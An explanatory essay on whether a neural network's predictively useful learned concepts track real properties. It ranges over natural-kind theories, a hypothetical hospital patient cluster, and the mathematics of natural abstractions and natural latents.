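# Whether the predictive usefulness of a learned concept shows that it tracks a real property

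## What does it mean to ask whether a learned concept is real?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Engineers train the network by having it predict some part of its data, measuring the error, and changing the parameters to reduce it. Trained networks often contain internal variables that match categories people already use, such as whether a noun is plural or whether a review is favourable. These variables arise during training, without anyone programming them in, because they help the network predict. Separately trained networks often develop similar ones.

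This is a new form of an old question in the philosophy of science: whether a concept's predictive success shows that it picks out something real. Philosophers have long asked this about the categories of chemists and biologists, and about everyday ones like "dog" and "hurricane". To ask it about a network, we need to know how the network learns a concept, what it means for the concept to be useful, and what "real" means, since the word has several senses.

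### How a network comes to have a concept nobody gave it

A language model reads text in small pieces, or tokens, and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error at that position, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a confident wrong prediction produces a large loss. The training procedure calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this many thousands of times. The model computes its predictions through layers of intermediate values, which the training procedure does not label. But if some combination of those values varies with the mood of the text, and later layers can use it to improve the predictions, the updates strengthen it. A learned abstraction, or learned concept, is an internal variable that a system forms and uses in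 this way.

In the best-known early example, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network with 4,096 internal units to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) of 82 million Amazon product reviews. Although the training used no sentiment labels, they found a single unit whose value followed the sentiment of the text. A simple cutoff on that value sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 units. When they fixed the unit at its positive or negative value, the network generated reviews with the matching sentiment, though some negative reviews included praise. This result matters more than the accuracy because it shows that the network's own output depends on the unit, not only that an observer can read sentiment from it.

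Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, provide some evidence that reducing prediction error leads a model to learn such variables. They followed twelve concepts, including part of speech and type of named entity, through the training of two small open language models. At 19 points in training, they located the directions in each model's internal space from which a simple classifier could read each concept. They then measured how strongly the loss responded to changes along those directions, using random directions and randomly labelled data as baselines. This sensitivity first peaked before the concept's readability rose most steeply for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. We would expect this order if reducing the loss causes the model to learn the concept, but timing alone cannot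 establish the cause.

Networks can learn features that don't help predict the next token. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trace these features to two indirect routes. A network may compute a value at one position because later positions will use it. And because the network uses the same parameters at every position, a variable that helps at one position can also appear at others. They trained a network on random games of the board game Othello and found that it kept track even of squares with no bearing on the next legal move. For those squares, the direct contribution of the next-move error was indistinguishable from zero, while both indirect contributions were positive. So training keeps features that help prediction somewhere in the sequence, even if they don't help predict the next token.

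Statisticians have a term for what a learned abstraction might correspond to. A latent variable is a quantity in a model that no one observes directly and that serves to explain or predict what people do observe. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) simply defines a concept as a latent variable with a limited set of values, such as tense, topic or sentiment, that lies behind a text. Working from a similar model, *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) derives a result about what next-token prediction recovers. Under conditions that the paper describes as mild, the network's internal representation *f* of a context *x* is approximately

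*f*(*x*) ≈ *A* · log *p*(*c* | *x*),

where *c* stands for the latent variables, *p*(*c* | *x*) for their probabilities given the context, and *A* for a fixed matrix. In words, the network ends up holding a linear mixture of the (log) odds on each hidden factor. The derivation assumes from the start that hidden factors of this sort generated the text. It bears on whether a network would find them, and is no evidence that they are there.

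### What predictive usefulness consists in

"Predictive usefulness" covers three properties that often travel together.

A concept compresses data if using it lets one describe the data in fewer bits. Suppose a review contains twenty adjectives, each either favourable or unfavourable. Recording which are favourable takes twenty bits if each is coded separately, but only one bit if all twenty match the reviewer's overall verdict. Better prediction allows better compression, because an efficient code uses −log₂ *p* bits for a symbol to which the model gave probability *p*, so lowering the loss shortens the code. The network of Radford and colleagues reached 1.12 bits per byte on text that takes 8 bits per byte uncompressed.

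A predicate is projectible if its observed instances give good grounds for expecting the same of unobserved ones. Khalidi (2024), in *Natural Kinds*, contrasts "dog" and "water" with "round and green things", which include Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls. Someone who has studied a few dogs can predict a good deal about the next one, but someone who has studied a few round green things can predict little more than that the next will be round and green. A concept can also be projectible in one domain and less so in another. What the review network learned from product reviews carried over to film reviews, but its accuracy on business reviews levelled off after about ten labelled examples. Its makers suggest that it had learned nothing from product reviews about matters like hospitality and atmosphere.

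Convergence occurs when separately trained learners arrive at similar concepts, or at similar relations among concepts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes the usual way to measure it. For each network, researchers compute how similar its internal states are for every pair of inputs, and then compare the two networks' tables of similarities. For example, two networks agree in part if each has similar states for a cat and a tiger and a very different state for a bus. Huh and colleagues, who proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024, found that this agreement grows as models get larger and better, and attributed it to a single underlying reality that all the models approximate.

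A concept can also have some of the three properties without the others. Suppose that, because of a formatting error, every complaint in a collection of reviews ends with the same line of boilerplate. A variable for that line would compress the collection, and every network trained on the collection would probably form one, but the variable would be useless on reviews from anywhere else.

### Four claims inside "it is real"

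Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, asks whether learned representations are "discoveries of genuine patterns or useful constructions". Sorting five machine-learning papers by the view they seemed to assume, Culcu found three that treated structure as a human construction and none that treated it as existing independently in nature. Five papers and one coder are too few to show anything about the field. The choice between discovery and construction is also too coarse, since a person who calls a learned concept real may be making any of four claims:

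1. The pattern claim: there is a regularity in the data, and the concept captures it.
2. The kind claim: the regularity marks a kind, and not an arbitrary or merely convenient grouping.
3. The independence claim: what the concept captures does not exist, or have its character, because of what people think, feel or do.
4. The reference claim: the learner's concept is about that thing, and not about something else that goes along with it.

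A pattern need not correspond to a natural kind. The word "jade" is useful in a jeweller's catalogue, where it stands for a certain look, hardness and price. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) points out that the name covers two distinct minerals, so a chemist who analysed one piece and generalised to the next could be wrong. The same entry treats support for induction as necessary for a natural kind but not sufficient. Philosophers disagree about what else is required.

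A kind can depend on minds. Whether someone is married depends on a society's conventions, but Khalidi notes that in many societies unmarried men differ from married men in life expectancy, political views and rates of imprisonment, so the category supports inferences well beyond its own definition. Some philosophers would refuse to call it a natural kind because they reserve the term for groupings that owe nothing to human interests and actions. On a looser usage, a natural kind reflects the structure of the world and not *only* the interests of those who classify, so whether a category is a kind and whether it is independent of minds are separate questions. A property can also be independent of minds without defining a kind. An object's mass doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but the things that weigh exactly one kilogram do not form a kind.

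Finally, even if a mind-independent property exists, a network's state may vary with it without referring to it. Suppose a network learns from weather reports and forms a variable that rises on hot days. The variable rises with the air temperature, the height of the mercury in the thermometer and the numerals the forecaster typed, and it could be about any of them. Landau and Keren connect this difficulty to a problem the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. If a horse seen in poor light triggers the brain state that dogs usually trigger, correlation alone cannot settle whether the state represents dogs and is wrong in this case, or represents dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light and is right. Comparing networks doesn't settle the question either, because it stays open even when two networks agree perfectly in their similarities. Landau and Keren think that answering it requires looking at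 how the rest of the system uses the state.

Many disagreements about convergence concern the later claims rather than the pattern claim. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) contrasts a realist reading with a pragmatist one. On the realist reading, all learners are moving toward the same target, and any deviation means incomplete learning. Pragmatists study how environments, objectives and architectures shape representations, whether or not these match an objective truth. On both readings, the learners have found a regularity.

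### Realism and its opponents

Scientific realism is the view that successful theories are approximately true and that their central terms refer to real things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* divides this view into three commitments: the world science investigates exists independently of minds, scientific statements about it are literally true or false, and the best theories give knowledge of it, including the parts no one can observe. A realist about a learned concept will therefore want at least the independence and reference claims. The kind claim is more optional, since some realists hold that people group mind-independent properties into kinds by convention.

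Instrumentalists treat theories and concepts as tools for prediction, which can succeed without describing reality. In the traditional version, talk of unobservable things has no literal meaning, and "electron" might just mean a white streak in a cloud chamber. Bas van Fraassen's later and milder constructive empiricism takes such talk literally but recommends believing only what a theory implies about observable things. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) observes that a deep network can look like the perfect instrumentalist device because it may map observations to predictions with no explicit theory in between. It also notes that protein models trained on sequences acquire representations of structure and function that nobody supplied. An instrumentalist can accept this by treating those representations as merely useful patterns.

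Naturalist moral realists hold that there are moral facts, that these do not depend on anyone's beliefs or attitudes, and that they are natural facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) tentatively describes natural facts as the sort that scientific methods reveal. On one common account, natural facts can be part of causal explanations of experience. If moral facts can be too, they might be useful to a system that learns to predict human experience. Opponents of the view include non-naturalists, who accept moral facts but think they are a category of their own, and several schools that deny that there are any attitude-independent moral facts.

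### Four test cases

Temperature is the most favorable case for a realist. One number summarizes the motion of an enormous number of molecules and supports reliable inference, thermometers that work on different principles give matching readings, and no one's opinion changes it. Because temperature is a quantity and not a kind of thing, the claim that it is a natural kind becomes the claim that it is a natural property. For a concept learned by a network, the main open question is what, if anything, the concept refers to.

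The philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour predicate "grue" illustrates the opposite worry, that a concept may fit all the evidence so far and still be unreliable for predicting the next case.

Money shows that a concept can be useful even when the thing it describes depends on what people think. *John Searle's ontology of money, and its critics* summarises the philosopher's view that a piece of paper counts as money because people collectively recognise it as money. Without that recognition, it is only paper. Yet prices and wages follow patterns that an economist can study and that may surprise everyone involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* accordingly distinguishes what sets up a social category from what the category consists in once it is set up.

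Moral wrongness is a harder case. A concept of wrongness helps to predict what people will condemn, punish and apologise for, so the pattern claim looks safe, but all the claims after it are disputed. J. L. Mackie, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism* reconstructs, held that moral judgements purport to describe objective requirements that bind people whatever they happen to want. Because he thought no such requirements exist, he concluded that all simple moral judgements are false. If Mackie is right, the word "wrong" has great predictive value but matches no property that anything has.

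According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, usually only a small summary of the information about a physical system matters far away from it. Under this hypothesis, these summaries are the high-level concepts that people typically use, and a wide variety of learners, human or artificial, will come to use approximately the same ones.

Some people who work on AI safety hope that moral concepts are among them. If so, a network that learned to predict human writing would pick up the concept of wrongness without anyone defining it, and engineers could use that concept to direct the system's aims. How reassuring this is depends on which of the four claims holds. If only the pattern claim holds, the network has a good model of what people call wrong, including their prejudices. If wrongness depends on human attitudes, it is unsurprising that networks trained on human text agree about it, and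 their agreement is a poor guide to what a learner without that text would find. If the network's concept refers to disapproval but the human word refers to something else, the two will match except where people are mistaken about what is wrong.

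## What would make a category a real kind and not only a useful grouping?

Philosophers have proposed several standards for calling a category a real kind, and we can test one example against all of them. Suppose a network learns to predict the next entry in one hospital's patient records, and one of its internal variables is high for about a tenth of the patients. These patients tend to share eight findings, including fatigue, swollen joints and an unusual blood result. Doctors have no name for this group, but knowing that a patient belongs to it improves predictions about patients at the same hospital who were not in the training data. The group might reflect one disease, two diseases, or the way the hospital keeps its records.

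Marc Ereshefsky and Thomas Reydon object even to the requirement that a kind support induction. Many biologists define a species as a branch of the family tree. When a population splits, the two branches may share most of their properties for a long time, but these biologists still classify them as separate species. Chakravartty answers in *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism* that ancestry is projectible, since biologists can use an organism's ancestry to infer how it is related to other species and explain how its traits evolved. On this broader view of induction, patients infected by the same microbe could form a kind even if their symptoms differed, and a network that grouped patients by symptoms would miss it.

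### Something underneath the symptoms

The most demanding standard comes from Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who argued in the 1970s that kinds have hidden essences, properties that make a thing a member of its kind whatever it looks like. In Kripke's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* describes, a metal that looked just like gold but lacked the atomic number 79 would not be gold. Similarly, if explorers found reptiles that looked like tigers, we would deny that they were tigers. For the hospital cluster, the essence might be a particular mutation. Patients with the mutation would then have the disease even if they had no symptoms, and having all eight findings without the mutation would not be enough.

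Many philosophers took this view to follow from Kripke's and Putnam's theory of how names refer. Nathan Salmon showed that it does not. The argument he examined runs as follows:

1. Something is water if and only if it is the same substance as this sample.
2. This sample has the chemical structure H₂O.
3. Being the same substance consists in having the same chemical structure.
4. So, necessarily, all water has the structure H₂O.

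The third premise is itself a claim about essences, and it does not follow from any theory of names. Similarly, if researchers found a mutation in every patient with the disease, they would still need a reason to define the disease by the mutation rather than, say, by the immune reaction it sets off.

Some essentialists also require sharp boundaries between kinds. Chlorine has 17 protons and argon has 18, and no atom falls between them. Symptoms usually vary by degree, so a cluster of symptoms would fail this test unless something discrete lay beneath it.

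On Richard Boyd's account, a kind is a homeostatic property cluster, a family of properties that occur together because some mechanism makes departures from the combination unlikely to last. No single property is required, and the boundaries can be vague. For example, the deep-sea worm *Riftia pachyptila* has no gut and depends on bacteria that live inside it. A worm without the traits that keep the bacteria alive would not survive, so those traits stay together from one generation to the next. Boyd treated species as the model case and applied the same account to moral goodness.

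The hospital cluster would meet Boyd's standard if, for example, one self-sustaining immune reaction inflamed the joints, tired the patient and altered the blood. But Carl Craver objects that researchers decide partly by convention where one mechanism ends and whether two mechanisms are of the same kind. They might count all such reactions as one mechanism or as a different mechanism for each trigger, and the number of diseases would change accordingly. Matthew Slater drops the requirement for a mechanism and asks only that the cluster be stable enough for induction and explanation. That avoids Craver's problem, but it also removes much of what separated Boyd's standard from predictive success.

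In *Cognitive Kinds*, Khalidi keeps causation but not the requirement of a stabilising mechanism. He describes kinds as "nodes in causal networks". If we drew arrows from causes to effects in some domain, the kinds would be the points with many connections. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, summarises the idea as a set of core properties that give rise to others. Khalidi thinks Boyd's stricter version excludes too much, because properties can belong together through their function or their relations to other things, and because independent causes can repeatedly produce the same combination without keeping it stable. Unlike many essentialists, he does not require a kind to have a microscopic property or a property shared by every member.

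Khalidi's standard still requires more than correlation. Suppose doctors at this hospital order the same set of tests whenever a patient reports fatigue, and the tests often turn up harmless abnormalities. The records would contain a cluster, and representing it would improve the network's predictions, but the cause of the cluster would be the doctors' habit and not an illness. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to intervene, for instance by testing patients at random or by treating one of the findings and seeing whether the others change.

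### Similarity that minds do not confer

Any collection of objects, however miscellaneous, corresponds to some property, if only that of belonging to the collection. David Lewis held that a small minority of properties are perfectly natural, meaning that they mark objective similarities, and that others are natural to lesser degrees. According to Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, Lewis used natural properties to determine when two objects are duplicates, a notion he needed for his theory of causation, and to fix the vocabulary for stating the laws of nature.

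The second use shows why he thought that usefulness to us could not be enough. For Lewis, the laws are the axioms of whichever true system best combines simplicity with information about the world. If we could choose any vocabulary, we could invent a predicate *F* that applies to everything in exactly those worlds where our favourite system is true. "Everything is *F*" would then be the only law we needed, being both very short and as informative as the whole system. To block this trick, Lewis required the laws to mention only perfectly natural properties. (He also gave naturalness a part in fixing what words refer to.)

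Lewis rejected the suggestion that some properties are more natural because our minds happen to represent them. By the same reasoning, a network cannot make a property natural by forming a variable for it. The hospital cluster would not be perfectly natural, since its definition in terms of basic physics would be enormously long. At best it would be modestly natural. Some of Lewis's successors are more lenient and let each special science start from its own basic predicates. They hold that the world still constrains the choice, because a science that starts from the wrong predicates will not arrive at a good system of laws. On that approach, the cluster might belong in the best system for medicine.

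Peter Gärdenfors has proposed a standard that depends on minds. He represents concepts as regions in a geometric space where similar things lie close together, and he requires a natural concept to occupy a convex region, meaning that anything between two members is also a member. The shades we call green form such a region. He later argued with Igor Douven that such regions are a good compromise for creatures that have limited memory and need to learn quickly. Scholz and Vosgerau object that fictional kinds can satisfy these criteria as well as actual ones can, and that the criteria therefore measure how economical a concept is for its user. The objection also applies to networks, which represent similar inputs by nearby states. A compact region for the hospital cluster would show that the category is economical for the network to use, but we would need other evidence that it matches a division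 among patients.

### Standards that begin with usefulness

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Daniel Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data that uses it is shorter than a complete element-by-element record, whether or not anyone has found that description. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients belong to the cluster, each of the eight findings occurs in 90% of members and 5% of other patients, and the findings are independent of one another once we know who belongs. A plain table of yeses and noes takes 8,000 bits. An efficient code that uses only the overall frequency of each finding (13.5%) takes about 4,570. If we first record who belongs to the cluster, which takes about 470 bits, and then code the findings accordingly, the total falls to about 2,910 bits, plus the few bits needed to state the percentages. The cluster therefore easily qualifies as a real pattern in Dennett's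 sense, and would do so even if it came from the hospital's testing habits.

In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), James Ladyman and Don Ross used this idea as the basis for a general theory of what exists. Their version requires a real pattern to be projectible as well as compressive. It also excludes a pattern if a simpler one yields the same predictions. This would disqualify the hospital cluster if a record of which doctor saw the patient predicted the findings equally well. Chakravartty doubts that any such test can identify natural kinds, because different purposes call for different degrees of compactness and it is unclear why the most compact description should be the one that matches nature.

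Laura Franklin-Hall proposed in 2015 that natural kinds are "categorical bottlenecks", categories that would serve a wide range of inquirers with different aims and abilities. Insurers and physicians, for example, want to predict different things about the hospital's patients. If the cluster would serve both groups, and also a researcher who worked only from tissue samples, it has a better claim to be a bottleneck than a category that only insurers need. Franklin-Hall presents this as an anti-realist account. It makes kinds less parochial than any one group's categories, but they are still kinds because they are useful to inquirers.

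Magnus (2012), in *Scientific enquiry and natural kinds*, proposes that a category is a natural kind for a domain if successful science of that domain cannot do without it. Success includes explanation as well as accurate prediction. Magnus calls the account pragmatic but realist. Because kinds are relative to domains on this account, a biologist who divides a pig into cells and a biochemist who divides it into molecules can both be right. To qualify as a natural kind for medicine, the hospital cluster would have to help predict or explain something that existing diagnoses could not.

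Weak conventionalists hold only that our actual categories probably fail to match whatever natural divisions there are, a view many attribute to John Locke. Strong conventionalists hold that no kinds exist independently of the people who classify, so a botanist's classification of plants is no more natural than a cook's. On this view, the hospital cluster would become a kind if doctors began to treat it as one, which they might do for good practical reasons.

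### The hospital cluster under each standard

In the table, we assume we know only what the network's performance shows, which is that the cluster shortens the records and predicts findings for new patients at the same hospital.

| Standard | Verdict so far | Further evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden essence (Kripke, Putnam) | Not established | An underlying property that all and only the members have, and a reason to define the disease by it |
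| Homeostatic property cluster (Boyd) | Undecided | A mechanism that keeps the findings together |
| Node in a causal network (Khalidi) | Undecided | Experiments showing that the findings are causally connected in patients, and not only through testing habits |
| Naturalness (Lewis) | Not perfectly natural; perhaps natural to a low degree | A reasonably short definition in terms of more basic natural properties |
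| Real pattern (Dennett) | Real | None, once the saving exceeds the cost of describing the cluster |
| Real pattern (Ladyman and Ross) | Plausible | Success beyond this hospital's records, and no simpler pattern that predicts the same things |
| Categorical bottleneck (Franklin-Hall) | Undecided | Usefulness to inquirers with very different aims, instruments and abilities |
| Indispensable to a science (Magnus) | Not established | Medical predictions and explanations that fail without the category |
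| Conventionalism | A kind if medicine adopts it | Evidence that doctors have reason to adopt it |

### How the aim of a cluster analysis changes its result

In practice, what counts as a cluster depends on what the analyst wants, although in the example we have so far assumed that the records contain one cluster to which the standards apply. Hennig (2018), in *What are the true clusters?*, lists thirteen properties that people may want clusters to have, including small differences within each cluster, large gaps between clusters and a typical member that represents the rest well. These properties can conflict. For example, a long, thin band of data points may be densely connected from end to end, but the points at its ends may be very far apart.

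Hennig illustrates the problem with a single probability distribution over points on a plane, made by mixing five Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. An analyst who wants to recover the sources of the data should report five clusters. But two of the five share a centre, so the mixture has only four peaks. Two of those peaks have no deep valley between them, so an analyst looking for separate regions of high density can reasonably report three clusters.

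There is also a second set of five. The popular method called *k*-means divides the data into a chosen number of clusters, *k*, so as to minimise

Σᵢ ‖*x*ᵢ − *a*₍ᵢ₎‖²,

where *x*ᵢ is a data point and *a*₍ᵢ₎ is the centre of the cluster to which the method assigns it. With *k* set to five, the best division does not match the five original components. Some components are widely spread, and *k*-means penalises long distances within a cluster. The result looks odd on a plot, but Hennig considers it the true clustering for someone who wants five points that represent the data as closely as possible.

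Hennig counts the classification of diseases among the uses of cluster analysis. A hospital manager who wants a few typical patients for planning should divide the records differently from a researcher looking for groups with gaps between them. Clusters based on blood tests also need not match clusters based on prescriptions, and no automatic procedure can determine which the hospital ought to care about. The absence of a cluster does not show that a category is unreal, either. Hennig notes that men and women may give much the same answers to an attitude survey, and then no analysis of the answers will recover the distinction.

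More data would not always settle how many components there are. A distribution very close to Hennig's could contain more than five components, and telling the two apart would take a very large sample. The "true" number of components is well defined only if the assumed mathematical form is exactly right, which statisticians do not expect of real data.

### Do our interests make the kinds?

Chakravartty argues that philosophers who tie kinds to usefulness for inquirers have given up realism about kinds, often without noticing. Realism, in his sense, is the view that the categories themselves exist whether or not anyone thinks they do. A conventionalist holds that a category is a kind because we recognise it as one. Realists and conventionalists can both accept that some categories work much better than others, so inductive success does not by itself favour realism.

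Chakravartty's argument begins with the variety of successful classifications. Biologists sort organisms into species by ancestry, by ability to interbreed and by ecological role, and the resulting groups cut across one another. The biologists' interests could be filtering, or picking out some of the many categories that already exist. They could instead be constituting, so that a category becomes a kind because it suits the inquirers' purposes. Chakravartty finds several self-described realists wavering between the two views. Magnus writes that kinds exist independently of us, but also that they depend on us insofar as science is something we do. Boyd insisted that human practices alter the world's causal structure only by causal means, yet he also wrote that "natural kinds are social constructions".

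A consistent realist would choose filtering, but Chakravartty thinks this leads to a dilemma. Categories from outside science also support successful inductions. For example, many indigenous classifications group bats with birds, which supports good inferences because both typically have wings and light bones, eat fruit and insects, and spread seeds. If the realist accepts only some successful categories, she needs a test for which ones are natural. Chakravartty considers scientific authority, importance and epistemic superiority, and argues that each reflects human purposes, so adopting any of them as the test is itself a convention. If she accepts every successful category, she must count money as mind-independent, even though it depends on people's beliefs.

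The realist can reply, following Khalidi, that our interests determine which causal structures we study but do not shape those structures, except where people are part of the causal process. Hennig's example supports this, although Hennig is a constructivist. The analyst decides whether to ask about peaks or about sources, but if she asks about peaks, the answer is four regardless of what she wants it to be.

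The reply answers the worry that interest-relative categories are arbitrary. But Chakravartty can accept most of the reply, because he allows that claims about kinds may be objectively true. He compares his position to that of a philosopher who believes that only the smallest particles exist, but who can still give the correct height of a table because particles arranged in the shape of a table have a height. Chakravartty denies that the category exists in addition to the similarities, clusters and causes that make statements about it true. This denial makes very little difference to someone deciding whether to rely on the hospital cluster.

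The part of Chakravartty's dilemma that concerns money is also weaker than it looks, since anyone who separates the kind claim from the independence claim can call money a kind without contradiction. His argument about privilege is stronger. Even if the world determines the answer to every question, it may not make any question better than another. Khalidi has argued that some purposes are epistemically better because they aim at prediction and explanation, but Chakravartty replies that what counts as a better explanation varies between inquiries.

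### What "real" means when usefulness is enough

Dennett's standard defines reality so that compression, one form of predictive usefulness, is enough to make something real. Ladyman and Ross also define reality through usefulness but require more of it, and Franklin-Hall does the same for kinds. Magnus's view is similar, but he also requires explanation. An advantage of these definitions is that we can often check whether a category meets them. For example, an engineer can measure how much a variable shortens the records without knowing anything about disease.

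The disadvantage is that the word "real" explains less. Someone who says that the network predicts well because the cluster is real seems to be giving a reason for its success. If "real" means only that the cluster allows a shorter description, her reason is that the records can be compressed because they contain something that makes them compressible. We still learn that the regularity is in the records and was not invented by the network, but we don't learn why it is there or whether it will last. Khalidi treats predictive success as evidence that a category is a real kind, not as what makes it one. We cannot inspect the world without using some categories, so we judge them by how well they help us predict and explain, and infer that the successful ones track causal structure. Because that inference can fail, "real" means more when he uses it.

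Magnus invites anyone who objects to the label "natural kinds" to read it as "schnatural schkinds" throughout. The choice of label is harmless as long as nobody draws conclusions that only a stricter sense would support. A doctor who hears that the hospital cluster is a real disease will assume that its members are ill for the same reason, and so expect a treatment that works for some to work for others. Boyd's mechanism or Khalidi's causal connections would give her grounds for that assumption, but a saving of 1,660 bits would not.

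## What does the mathematics of natural abstractions guarantee?

Two learners can make exactly the same predictions while using different internal variables. For example, one might track the temperature of a gas and the other the motion of its molecules. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that in practice learners have little choice about which concepts to use. Its supporters have proved theorems about when one learner's concept must be computable from another's.

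### The hypothesis and its first theorems

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), developed the hypothesis in a series of online posts. An early post, *Alignment By Default*, argues that a model that predicts the world well enough must somehow contain the things its predictions depend on, including trees and human values, so the main problem is finding them there. *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) later stated the hypothesis for most high-level human concepts. A gear, for example, contains an enormous number of atoms, but the rest of the machine responds to little more than its rotation. Wentworth hoped eventually to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would find the abstractions in any environment.

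Wentworth's telephone theorem, one of his early results, concerns a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before. Information about the start of the chain can never increase from one link to the next, so it eventually levels off, and whatever survives in the limit passes from link to link perfectly. Critics noted in 2023 that most useful concepts do not survive to the limit; the speed of a gear, for example, matters across a room but not in another galaxy. They added that the theorem does not show that the surviving information is small or that any learner would represent it. Wentworth agreed with much of this. In a reply to *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research*, which found the technical ideas unimpressive, he also conceded that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend the results to finite approximations.

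Few people work on the problem (Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers), but the theory has since changed a good deal. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) sets out the current theorems, which need no infinite chain and have explicit error bounds.

### Two observers of a gas

Alice and Bob have each learned a probabilistic model of the same gas. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of it. The theorems assume that the two models give the same probabilities for these observables:

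*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Alice's model) = *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Bob's model).

The models may still use entirely different latent variables. In a simple version of the example, the gas is in equilibrium at either 20 °C or 30 °C, and neither observer knows which.

A latent variable Λ satisfies the mediation condition if the two observables are independent once its value is known:

*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) · *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).

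Temperature does this for the gas. Before Alice knows the temperature, fast molecules in one chunk lead her to expect fast molecules in the other. Once she knows it, she can learn practically nothing more about the second chunk from the first.

A latent Λ satisfies the redundancy condition if each observable alone determines its value, so that Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. Temperature also very nearly satisfies this condition, because each chunk contains so many molecules that their average energy indicates the temperature very precisely.

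A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy, so it contains all the information that connects the two chunks and none that belongs to only one of them. A complete list of the molecules in the left chunk is a mediator, but it contains too much information to be reconstructed from the right chunk. A variable that always equals 7 is redundant, but it contains too little information to explain anything.

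### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

The central theorem covers any two latents over the same observables. If Λ is a mediator and Λ′ is redundant, then Λ determines Λ′.

When Λ is held fixed, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent by mediation, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are also independent. By redundancy, both of these equal Λ′. A quantity that is independent of itself cannot vary, so Λ′ has only one possible value for each value of Λ.

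Real variables rarely meet the conditions exactly, so the theorem also has an approximate form. Let ε_med be the information, in bits, that the observables still share once Λ is known. Let ε_red be the most uncertainty about Λ′ that either observable leaves when taken alone. Then the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once Λ is known is at most

ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams of probabilistic dependence. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a shorter algebraic proof.

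In their numerical example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often (the median result), then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias is an exact mediator because the two batches are independent given the bias. The first batch's majority is approximately redundant because the second batch nearly always has the same majority unless the bias is close to one half. Seeing only the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, compared with 1 bit before seeing either batch. The theorem therefore guarantees that the bias determines the first batch's majority to within about 0.12 bits.

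The guaranteed bound is higher than the true value. The first batch completely determines its own majority, so counting the two redundancy errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The true value, calculated directly, is about 0.04 bits.

### Why only natural latents are certain to translate

If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so the theorem guarantees that she could compute it from any mediator Bob uses as his latent. For example, Bob might track the velocity of every molecule in the left chunk and have no variable for temperature, but Alice could still compute the temperature from those velocities.

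The converse also holds. Bob can use *X*₁ itself as his latent, because once he knows *X*₁ in full, he can learn nothing more about it from *X*₂. Alice can then compute her latent from his only if hers is a function of *X*₁. Bob could equally well use *X*₂, so hers must be a function of *X*₂ too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition. So if Alice's latent is a mediator but not natural, Bob could use at least one latent that does not determine hers.

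If both of them use natural latents, each can compute the other's. Their variables then differ only as Celsius differs from Fahrenheit.

Wentworth and Lorell apply the result to scientific change. Suppose an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and its central concept was a natural latent over them. Any later theory that makes the same predictions and fully explains the connection between the parts will contain enough information to reconstruct the old concept. This helps realists, because one standard reason for doubting that successful theories describe reality is that scientists keep replacing them. But the result applies only to concepts that meet the conditions, and only to the extent that the old predictions were right.

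The theorems do not prove that a trained network will form a natural latent as a separate variable. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that it will, because a system that can pass only limited information between its parts will tend to keep the smallest mediator, and a natural latent is the smallest. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) reviews other proposed reasons for convergence, including that training favours simple representations and that few representations serve many tasks at once. It also notes that the extent of convergence remains unclear. Determining that extent requires measurements on trained networks.

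### When no natural latent exists

Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. Suppose that half of all days are hot, and two observers each report "hot" or "cold" and are right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. The true weather is an exact mediator between the two reports. But one report leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the weather, so the theorem guarantees very little. It limits the uncertainty in translation only to 0.94 bits, when the weather carries just 1 bit.

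No other latent would satisfy the conditions exactly. All four combinations of reports sometimes occur, so a variable that anyone could work out from either report alone would have the same value in every case, and a constant cannot explain why the reports tend to agree. The discussion of an earlier post on *Natural Latents* includes this point as a warning that exact natural latents depend heavily on probabilities of zero.

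More data can help. If each observer makes 25 reports a day, the majority of either observer's reports will be wrong less than once in a million days, so the weather becomes an excellent natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations this way, such as by treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two sets of 500.

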